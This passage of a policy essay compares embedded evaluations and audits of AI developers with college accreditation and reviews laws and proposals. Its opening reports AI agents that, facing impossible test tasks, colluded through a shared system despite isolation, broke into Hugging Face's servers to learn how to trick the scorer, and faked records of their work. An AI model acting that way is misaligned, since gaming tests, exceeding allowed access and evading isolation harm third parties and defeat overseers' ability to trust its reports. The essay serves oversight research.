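The second review followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared software system. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to trick the test's automated scorer.

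Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work in its offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small faked records of what an agent had done, mostly tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer.

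The reviewers got more complete evidence through their return visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. SACSCOC had no comparable check on what Chapel Hill told it in 2013.

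The report is also frank about its limits:

- The reviewers couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could request more datasets, and OpenAI provided several.
- They had too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents made errors that the reviewers missed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

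The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. The reviewers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than their accounts of individual agents' motives.

The scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the planned fixes were adequate, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. The review therefore covers how the agents behaved but little about how well OpenAI had managed them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the company's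 side and says that the outside assessment informed its analysis, but the reviewers did not check its claims.

### What two pilots can establish

The two reviews show that a developer can let outsiders work on sensitive systems and that those outsiders can learn useful things. A single review can prove that a flaw exists but not that few remain, and neither pilot was meant to assess a whole company.

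A second reviewer would help estimate how many flaws the first missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws and another, working independently, finds eight, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer has then found 40 percent of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer also found 40 percent of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, including six that neither reviewer found. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to find the easy ones. Nobody has published such a comparison for an AI developer, so we don't know whether Rein found most of the flaws within his reach or only a few.

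The pilots also can't show how a reluctant company would behave, because both hosts volunteered and OpenAI had a public incident to explain. We can't tell from two cases whether on-site reviews reduce incidents, since nobody knows how many would have happened without the reviews.

### What company heads promised and what has begun

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support, which is not a commitment to host evaluators.

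Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps since then. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

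OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce, a research organization, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve theirs.

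These terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources its assessment needs. An employee who noticed something odd could investigate it in another system, but an evaluator with limited access would have to ask for permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment, and thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than assessment. In OpenAI's favor, METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI may widen access after the pilot.

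### A longer review, mostly redacted

METR has also completed a longer assessment at Anthropic, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

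Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

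METR was able to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had.

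METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR needed the private version of the report to compare it with the public one, but could have read it without working on site at Anthropic.

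### Compared with a campus visit

The AI reviews were narrower than a campus visit, and the companies had more control over what the public learned.

| | Campus visit | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Date known far ahead | By agreement | By agreement, after the incident |
| Time on site | About three or four days | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
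| Breadth | The whole college | Some monitoring and security systems | Agents' behavior in one incident |
| Reviewers | A team of administrators from other colleges | One AI researcher | Three AI researchers |
| Access to staff | Meetings across the campus | Staff available for questions | In-depth talks with nine researchers |
| Editorial control | College may correct facts and respond | Full report stayed private | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information |
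| Follow-up | Progress reports, return visits and possible sanctions | Company patched some flaws | Fixes outside the review's scope |

The companies knew about all of these reviews in advance, whereas the hospital inspections during which deaths fell were unannounced. The advance notice mattered less at OpenAI, because the agents had left their messages before the reviewers arrived. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but recommend continuous assessment. Staff would find it hard to stay on their best behavior for months, and an evaluator who is always there can see how the company normally operates.

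Three of the reviews took similar amounts of work despite their different lengths. Nine reviewers spent three days at Chapel Hill in 2006, or 27 person-days. Rein's three weeks come to about 15 working days, and three people at OpenAI for six days make 18. But the Chapel Hill team covered a whole university, while Rein focused on one set of controls. The longer assessment at Anthropic took nearly 140 person-days for one question. At that rate, a developer-wide review as broad as an accreditor's would need far more evaluators than the pilots used. Charnock and colleagues would start with three areas: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as intended.

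College reviewers know how a college runs because they help to run one. AI evaluators know how models fail, but they may know less about a company's management or physical security. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest combining several organizations as the scope of a review grows. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without repeatable tests, a second evaluator can't check the first one's results.

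Employees may tell an on-site evaluator things they would not write in a formal response, including concerns they haven't raised with managers. But under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also weakens the kind of evidence that might have exposed the paper classes at Chapel Hill. The evaluator can still learn from a conversation which records to examine.

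Control over publication varies most. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than a hundred. In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that is stricter on the company. It can't veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms (Сизов, 2026). The heavily redacted assessment began two months before the announcement, under terms that let Anthropic remove anything nonpublic. METR's next reports will show whether the new terms give readers more evidence.

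Charnock and colleagues also mention that an agreement could let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if companies withdrew after bad reviews, the public would see mainly the good ones. A developer that withdraws should at least have to disclose that it did.

Accreditors often require colleges to report on their progress after a review, but neither pilot required this of the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that the company publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may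 achieve little if their findings don't influence developers' decisions.

### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

A campus visit lasts a few days, but an evaluator embedded at an AI developer may share an office with its staff for months. The evaluator comes to understand the company's work, but may also come to like its staff, accept its assumptions and hesitate to embarrass it.

METR has been open about this danger. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critical essay, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The essay concludes that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic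 to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The OpenAI report contains more direct evidence that dependence on access can influence a report, even without payment or bad faith. In a footnote, METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

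Other evidence counts against the strongest form of Gyges's criticism. METR rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in early 2026, and in November it disputed whether the company's models were still below a warning threshold. But these cases can't show what METR might have written if it did not need to be invited back.

METR takes no payment for these reviews, which removes the pressure that fees put on the Gujarat auditors. It does accept free model credits from the companies, worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation, but it spent those on the analysis. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An organization that specializes in embedded reviews will find operational independence hard to achieve, because it can't do its work unless a developer agrees to host it.

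OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods mainly as a way to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. To protect independence, the restriction would also have to cover jobs with the host. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Restrictions on later employment, whether with a competitor or the host, don't address friendships between evaluators and the host's staff.

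Rotating the people on a team would help keep them from becoming friends with the developer's staff, but the team would lose some of the knowledge that makes an embedded evaluator useful. The Gujarat auditors had to leave a factory after three years and still filed false reports, so rotation alone isn't enough. Backchecks by a second organization would be a better safeguard. OpenAI's four evaluators are a step toward this, but each covers its own subject, and none is assigned to recheck another's findings.

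Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is accurate about daily access, but a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their report. Until the law gives AI evaluators similar protection, a developer could at least promise to announce when it ends or narrows an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why.

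## AI audit laws and proposals compared with accreditation

A developer that invites an evaluator into its offices can also end the evaluation. Illinois has passed the first state law to limit that freedom, requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Bills in Congress would go further, and AI companies and researchers have published their own proposals.

Few of these laws and proposals draw on college accreditation. They are more often modeled on financial auditing, banking or aviation. The most detailed proposal for accreditation in AI would accredit the auditors instead of the developers. But they all raise questions that accreditors have faced for a century, such as who writes the standard, who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what happens after a bad finding.

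### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so there are no results to judge yet.

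Each developer writes most of the standard its auditor will apply. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. The Act doesn't say how strict the thresholds must be. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can carry out every step of making a biological weapon. A model that could do nine steps out of ten would fall below the threshold, and the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied.

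The developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The public would then learn that a commitment had been weakened, but the next audit would check the developer's compliance with the weaker version.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The Act bars payments that depend on the result and forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year. The Act doesn't require rotation, random assignment or a second team to recheck findings. Auditors must be competent and have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models, but no public body licenses them or disciplines careless ones.

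Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can make them read it on site and can forbid notes or copies. They must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material deviations, describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and say what kind of information it removed and why.

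State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy, while a college commission has its team's full report when it votes. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. An employee who told the auditor about a gap in the records would have to rely on other legal protection.

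A developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about severe risks or breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest developer the audit rule covers, which has $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may cost more than the fines. The state can't stop a developer from operating because of a poor audit. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but it can meet this requirement by filing a form and paying a fee.

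The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works as intended. This improves on self-reports, but the developer still decides what "as intended" means.

### Other laws and the White House accord

California's and New York's laws are very similar to the Illinois law but do not require an audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious safety incidents. These requirements are comparable to the self-study in accreditation, but neither state requires an equivalent of the site visit.

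The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI generally requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. These evaluators test a company's models but do not review the company itself.

In the United States, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

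The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has written the standard the auditor will apply. The companies have until the end of January to write their standards for internal controls and to set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that they have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls will cover. Hiring an auditor early would be useful if the auditor helped find gaps in the draft, but an auditor that helped write a standard would be less independent when checking it.

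### Three federal bills

The three main proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

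The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers for the regulator. Like accreditors, these bodies would make judgments that have public consequences.

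Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could bring in new methods and relieve the shortage of evaluators. But if every verifier's approval is worth the same, developers have a reason to pick the most lenient, as colleges do with accreditors. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would help with common harms but do little about catastrophes, because a careless verifier could easily go ten years without one.

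The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But the government would need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release. It would also gain the kind of influence that critics fear in the 2026 accreditation rule, since officials could favor friendly companies when deciding which models to block.

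### Plans from Anthropic and researchers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. Amodei would let the government block risky training. An earlier Amodei essay compared AI models to airplanes and used the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulation. Aviation is a better comparison than higher education for a technology that can kill bystanders.

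Anthropic's framework of June 2026 comes closer to solving the problem of who chooses the reviewer. According to The Decoder, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. Of these plans, the framework most resembles the Gujarat reform, but its value depends on who rates the evaluators, because developers might give strict ones low scores.

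Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. Auditors would check a whole company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices, so a company could not pass just by following weak policies of its own. They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the near-term goal for leading developers is the second-lowest.

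These levels would address a weakness in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which sets out options for companies that volunteer for a review. Companies that chose very different reviews could all truthfully say that outsiders had reviewed them, and a customer might not know the difference. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to change anything. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and AI experts also interview staff and examine logs and monitoring systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

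Homewood and colleagues also show how hard it is to turn a promise into something a reviewer can check. In one invented example, the aim is to keep a safety case (the company's argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The reviewer checks five things, including whether two people are monitoring the safety case, whether the company reviews threats every quarter, and whether staff meet after each release. A company could pass all five checks and still have an inaccurate safety case.

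They also describe a scale with five levels of maturity. At the top level, a company that promised to forecast when models will become dangerous would have to meet an outcome standard. Its forecasts would need to be consistently excellent, and the reviewer could recalculate their accuracy. But organizations often aim only for the third level, which requires a well-defined and consistent process.

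### Feature by feature

| Feature | College accreditation | State laws and EU Code | Federal bills | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The accreditor, on subjects that federal rules list | States: the developer, on subjects the law lists | SAFE: the government. FRONTIER: no binding federal safety standards | Homewood and colleagues: the developer. Brundage and colleagues: the developer, regulators and industry |
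| Who chooses and pays the reviewer | The accreditor chooses; member dues fund it | Illinois: the developer does both. California and New York: no audit | FRONTIER and MONITOR: private verifiers. SAFE: government evaluators | Anthropic: a rating and assignment system |
| What the reviewer may see | Self-study, evidence and people on campus | Illinois: everything reasonably necessary. EU: models under test | SAFE: models before internal or outside use | Brundage and colleagues: model internals, training, governance records and staff |
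| What the public sees | At WSCUC, the team report and decision letter | Illinois: a summary and redacted report | FRONTIER, as introduced: model cards | Homewood and colleagues: anything from silence to a detailed report |
| What follows a bad finding | Sanctions, and in the end loss of federal aid | Illinois: possible fines | The government could block dangerous models | Homewood and colleagues: no delay, or delay until the company complies |
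| Who oversees the reviewers | The Education Department, advised by NACIQI | Illinois: no dedicated body | A regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system | Brundage and colleagues: a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation |

Illinois gives its auditors wide access but sets small penalties for the problems they find. The federal bills would impose large penalties, but these would depend on reviewers whose independence is still uncertain. Accreditors have both wide access and the power to impose large penalties, yet they have sometimes failed to act.

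### Too few rivals to act as peers

Colleges have thousands of peers that could review them, and many don't compete with one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so a reviewer from one developer could gain by delaying another's product. Rivals could also agree to review one another leniently.

Suppose there are five developers, and two randomly chosen rivals review each one every year. A company that criticizes a rival has a 50 percent chance of facing that rival's reviewers at its next review. In an association of 200 colleges, with reviewers from four other colleges on each team, the chance would be about 2 percent.

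The best fix is to pair specialists who don't work for any developer with people who know how to review an organization. Homewood and colleagues rate AI evaluation firms highly for technical knowledge but found that they had no experience with compliance reviews. They rate the four largest accounting firms as strong on compliance reviews but weak on technical knowledge. A combined team would cover both areas, but it would cost more to set up and could leave it unclear who was responsible for a missed problem. Accounting firms may also sell other services to the developer, which gives them another reason to please it.

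The nuclear industry uses a model closer to peer review. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) organizes reviews of power plants and keeps the results confidential, though a plant may disclose that a review took place. AI companies might admit weaknesses more freely if their reviews were confidential, as the Dutch lecturers said they would inside their institutions. But the public would learn almost nothing, and a rival that learned of a new training method through a review could use it at once. Confidential peer review could help companies improve, but it couldn't replace an outside audit.

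### Trade secrets and antitrust law

An outside reviewer at an AI company may learn how to train its best model or get past its security, which is more sensitive than what a visitor to a college may learn about its finances or a dispute with the faculty. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and limiting each person to part of the material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize information too sensitive to share directly. But each protection weakens the review. People who see only fragments may miss connections between them, and a summary can omit a crucial fact. If reviewers can't keep notes, a second team will have trouble checking their work. A sensible compromise is to let a few team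 members see everything on site and to keep the records there for a later reviewer.

Antitrust law is another difficulty because it restricts agreements among competitors. If the leading developers jointly required a year of expensive testing, they might make models safer and also keep out smaller companies. The Justice Department made a similar accusation against the American Bar Association over its standards for law schools. Even requirements meant only to improve safety can keep out smaller companies, because some review costs are the same for small and large companies.

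An independent body could instead write the standards for government approval, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their "auditor of auditors". That would take longer, and the industry would still supply much of the expertise. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but that might protect self-serving rules like those the Justice Department challenged. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have adjusted a developer's duties to its size to limit the burden on small companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

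### Models that change within months

A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about 33 during a ten-year accreditation term. It would release about five even in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

Brundage and colleagues would use periodic, deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for systems that change from day to day. This makes more sense than shortening the accreditation cycle, because a full review every three months would exhaust the reviewers and still miss changes between visits.

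The main cost is skilled labor. If each area took nearly 140 person-days, as METR's longer assessment at Anthropic did, covering three areas after every major release would take about 1,400 person-days a year per developer, or six full-time evaluators. Repeat reviews might go faster.

Reviewers also need time to finish before their findings become irrelevant. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit within 90 days but not 60. Such a rule would slow the companies that obeyed it and might give an advantage to those beyond its reach.

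### Harm to outsiders

A bad college mainly harms its students and the taxpayers who support them, but an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the product. The Illinois law addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Customers may have little reason to pay extra to prevent such harm to strangers, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

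Liability can make a developer take harm to outsiders into account, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth the cost to society but not to the developer.

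Liability can also make self-reports less candid. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Brundage and colleagues would give some legal protection to auditors and researchers who act in good faith, while trying not to leave victims without a remedy. That protection should not extend to a developer that learned of a serious flaw and ignored it.

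Because liability has these limits, someone must represent outsiders when the standard is written. The government could write the standard, as in the SAFE draft, or members of the public could have seats on the body that writes it. Either option would slow decisions and give politics more influence, but without one of them, developers and evaluators have too much control over what counts as safe enough.

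### What could take the place of student aid

An AI developer that passes an audit gains nothing comparable to a college's access to federal student aid.

Market access would be the closest substitute. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a favorable review would be extremely valuable. But a total ban could become another penalty too severe to use, especially against a model that many businesses already depend on. A regulator could adjust a delay more easily, holding back a release for two weeks while the company fixed a minor problem or for three months after a serious one. It could also restrict the model to fewer users. Delays would hold up useful products too, and they would not address risks from a company's internal use of a model unless the rule also covered that use, as the SAFE draft does.

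Governments could instead buy only from audited developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to public procurement, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defense. If a developer earned $10 billion a year and 4 percent came from government contracts, losing half of those contracts for a year would cost it $200 million, or 200 times the maximum first fine in Illinois. A purchasing rule needs no general licensing system, and agencies can match the penalty to the problem. But it would put little pressure on a company that sells mainly to consumers, and an agency with few suppliers may waive the requirement when it needs a particular model.

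Insurance could reward smaller improvements. An insurer that expected fewer claims from an audited developer could charge it less and would have its own reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit coverage in public contracts. Insurance would work best for harms common enough to price. In the $200 billion example, an insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would expect to lose only $1 million a year to the catastrophe, which is too little to justify a large discount or an expensive inspection.

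Companies already have some reason to want a good review, because it helps their reputation. Amodei writes that when recruits chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the pressure is plausible in an industry that competes for a small number of researchers. Rivals may also want proof of one another's safeguards, because some companies' frameworks tie the risk they will accept to what competitors have released. Relying on reputation takes little public money, but a company that is falling behind in the competition for customers may decide that protecting its reputation is too expensive.

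Procurement looks like the best place to start, because governments can require audits of the developers they buy from before they have agreed on a licensing system. An agency would have to specify how deep the audit must be and who may perform it. Otherwise a developer could qualify for public contracts with a minimal review, even if its safeguards were inadequate.
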